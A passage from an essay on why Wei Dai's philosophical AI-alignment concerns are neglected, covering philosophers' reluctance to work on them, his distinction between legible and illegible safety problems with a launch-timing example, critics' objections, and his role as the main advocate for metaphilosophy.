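Philosophers were the obvious people to take up the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former philosophy graduate student, guessed that a few hundred people a year follow much the same path as Dai, asking ever more basic questions, and end up in graduate school. There, he thought, they realise that they will never answer everything and settle for good publications in one small area. He had also noticed that the job market rewards people for defending their views stubbornly. One professor had a cynical theory that authors should not mention the flaws they find in their own arguments, because a reviewer who spots a flaw will want the paper published in order to write an easy reply.

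In 2019 Dai published a list of problems in alignment that philosophers could help with. By 2025 he had received a few appreciative comments but knew of no concrete results. That year he asked another philosopher, evidently Ord, why so few philosophers worked in alignment or closely with alignment researchers. The philosopher replied that 99% of academic philosophers had never heard of the possibility and would be unlikely to change their life's work if they had. Perhaps 50 were involved with effective altruism or AI safety. Some of them had worked on problems from the list, but others had not seen it or were not convinced it was the best use of their time. They also had no credible sign that AI developers wanted such work or would use it.

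The philosopher who had moved into AI safety full time had seriously considered working on these questions and decided against it. Understanding just one of them requires reading at least ten papers and probably writing something as long as a book, which few people will read. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the foundations of ethics, and convinced very few of his colleagues. In population ethics and decision theory, there are proofs that every possible answer has some unwelcome consequence, and philosophers disagree about which one to accept.

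Another participant in the discussion thought that this was a reason to slow AI down. The philosopher would have agreed if solving the problems first had seemed likely to improve the future greatly, but expected AI to help with them later. So in this case, the shortage of philosophers was partly due to the belief that the problems could be left until later. Dai had been saying for years that the questions were difficult, so their difficulty is not an argument against Dai's position.

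Dai compared the situation to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. The comparison was a little too strong by then, because a few philosophers worked on alignment at Anthropic. Arb Research lists Amanda Askell and Carlsmith among the people there. But philosophers at AI companies do not necessarily work on the problems that worry Dai, and Carlsmith's move to Anthropic led Dai to a new explanation of why those problems were neglected.

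### Legible and illegible problems

When Dai heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, he felt inexplicably bad, although he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, posted in November 2025, he worked out why. A safety problem is *legible* if company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow the release of an AI while the problem remains unsolved. A problem is *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow the release anyway.

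Suppose a company will launch a very powerful AI as soon as it has solved every problem its leaders can see, which will take four years. A problem they can't see would take ten years to solve, so they launch six years too early. If more researchers join and finish the visible problems in two years, the company launches eight years too early. But if somebody gets the leaders to see the hidden problem in time, they wait until the tenth year.

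Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may do no good or even cause harm, because it brings the launch forward. He also thought that making an illegible problem legible could be almost as valuable as solving it. He said the reasoning had only become explicit in his mind that day, although he had made a similar point to Leahy in 2023 about pauses that end when alignment seems solved.

The argument could also explain the neglect, since problems that leaders cannot see are often hard for researchers and funders to see too. But this explanation works only if the problem is real, and people would also see no problem if none existed. One critic suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and warned that Dai might divert scarce talent from urgent work into "fruitless navel-gazing".

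The same critic questioned whether leaders would really stop for a problem they could see. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders will launch regardless, solving visible problems is useful and does not bring the launch forward, and showing them a hidden problem does not delay it. Both parts of Dai's advice therefore assume that leaders would delay a launch over a problem they could see.

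Another commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that people who make AI more capable can defend themselves in the same way, since they are also building something that everyone eventually wants and relying on others not to release it before it is safe. The commenter still saw a difference, because capability research directly builds the dangerous thing. The commenter's own complaint about legible work was that it often makes the hidden problems worse, with training AI on human approval as the main example.

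Dai himself noted that Christiano might say some obscure problems can only be solved by people who have first worked on obvious ones. Someone who cannot get today's models to follow instructions is unlikely to align much more capable ones. Dai wanted to know how strong this dependence was, and whether there were even less visible problems that would be safer to work on.

Several readers asked for examples. Dai responded with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which sorts many of the issues he had written about over the years into philosophical problems, flaws in particular alignment plans, dangers from human nature, and questions of strategy. Some of these issues had become easier for others to see, perhaps partly because of him. Seeing the whole list left him somewhat hopeless about conveying them all to the people who mattered.

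Some people hoped that future AI advisers might understand the problems and explain them to leaders. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy. A commenter wondered whether anyone could make an AI better at philosophy without making it better at everything else, since philosophy depends on abilities such as precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion. If those abilities are enough, AI will become good at philosophy as it becomes more capable, and Person B was right to be relaxed. If philosophy takes more than that, an AI might reason precisely from bad intuitions.

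Dai thought people might achieve more if, instead of explaining each problem, they tried to convince leaders that there are probably important problems leaders cannot see, and that it is therefore very risky to decide based only on the visible ones. This message is much simpler, but it may be too simple to act on, because a leader who accepts it will never know when it is safe to go ahead.

### One main advocate

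For years Dai made most of the public case for metaphilosophy, and he said he was constantly confused to find himself the only person who frequently talked about it. Domenic compared him with Yudkowsky, who built a community around rationality by writing long series of essays and fan fiction. Dai had done nothing similar for metaphilosophy, and Domenic advised him to write more, and more often.

In his 2023 post Dai considered using his fame from cryptography to interest people in the problem, or funding a prize or grant programme himself, but he was not inclined to do either. His reasons included inertia, unfamiliarity and a fear of attracting people who did not think carefully enough. He also worried that paying people to take an interest might suggest that the ideas could not succeed on their merits. Leahy told him to start an institution, and another reader recommended regular retreats,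 having found that they worked well.

Because the argument depends so much on Dai, someone who dislikes his style or doubts one of his more unusual ideas has few other versions to turn to. Ruthenis's essay suggests that such dependence may be common in subjects without settled concepts. In an established science, several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, but new ways of dividing up a subject more often depend on a few individuals.

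A better campaigner might not have changed much. Dai was already well known on the forums, and many of the people best placed to help had read him and chosen other work. When Aldred asked what people could do, Dai first suggested talking about the problem more, because seeing no sign that others took it seriously might be holding people back as much as the lack of projects. If so, the neglect partly sustained itself, because people who privately agreed with him but said nothing made the subject look less worth working on.
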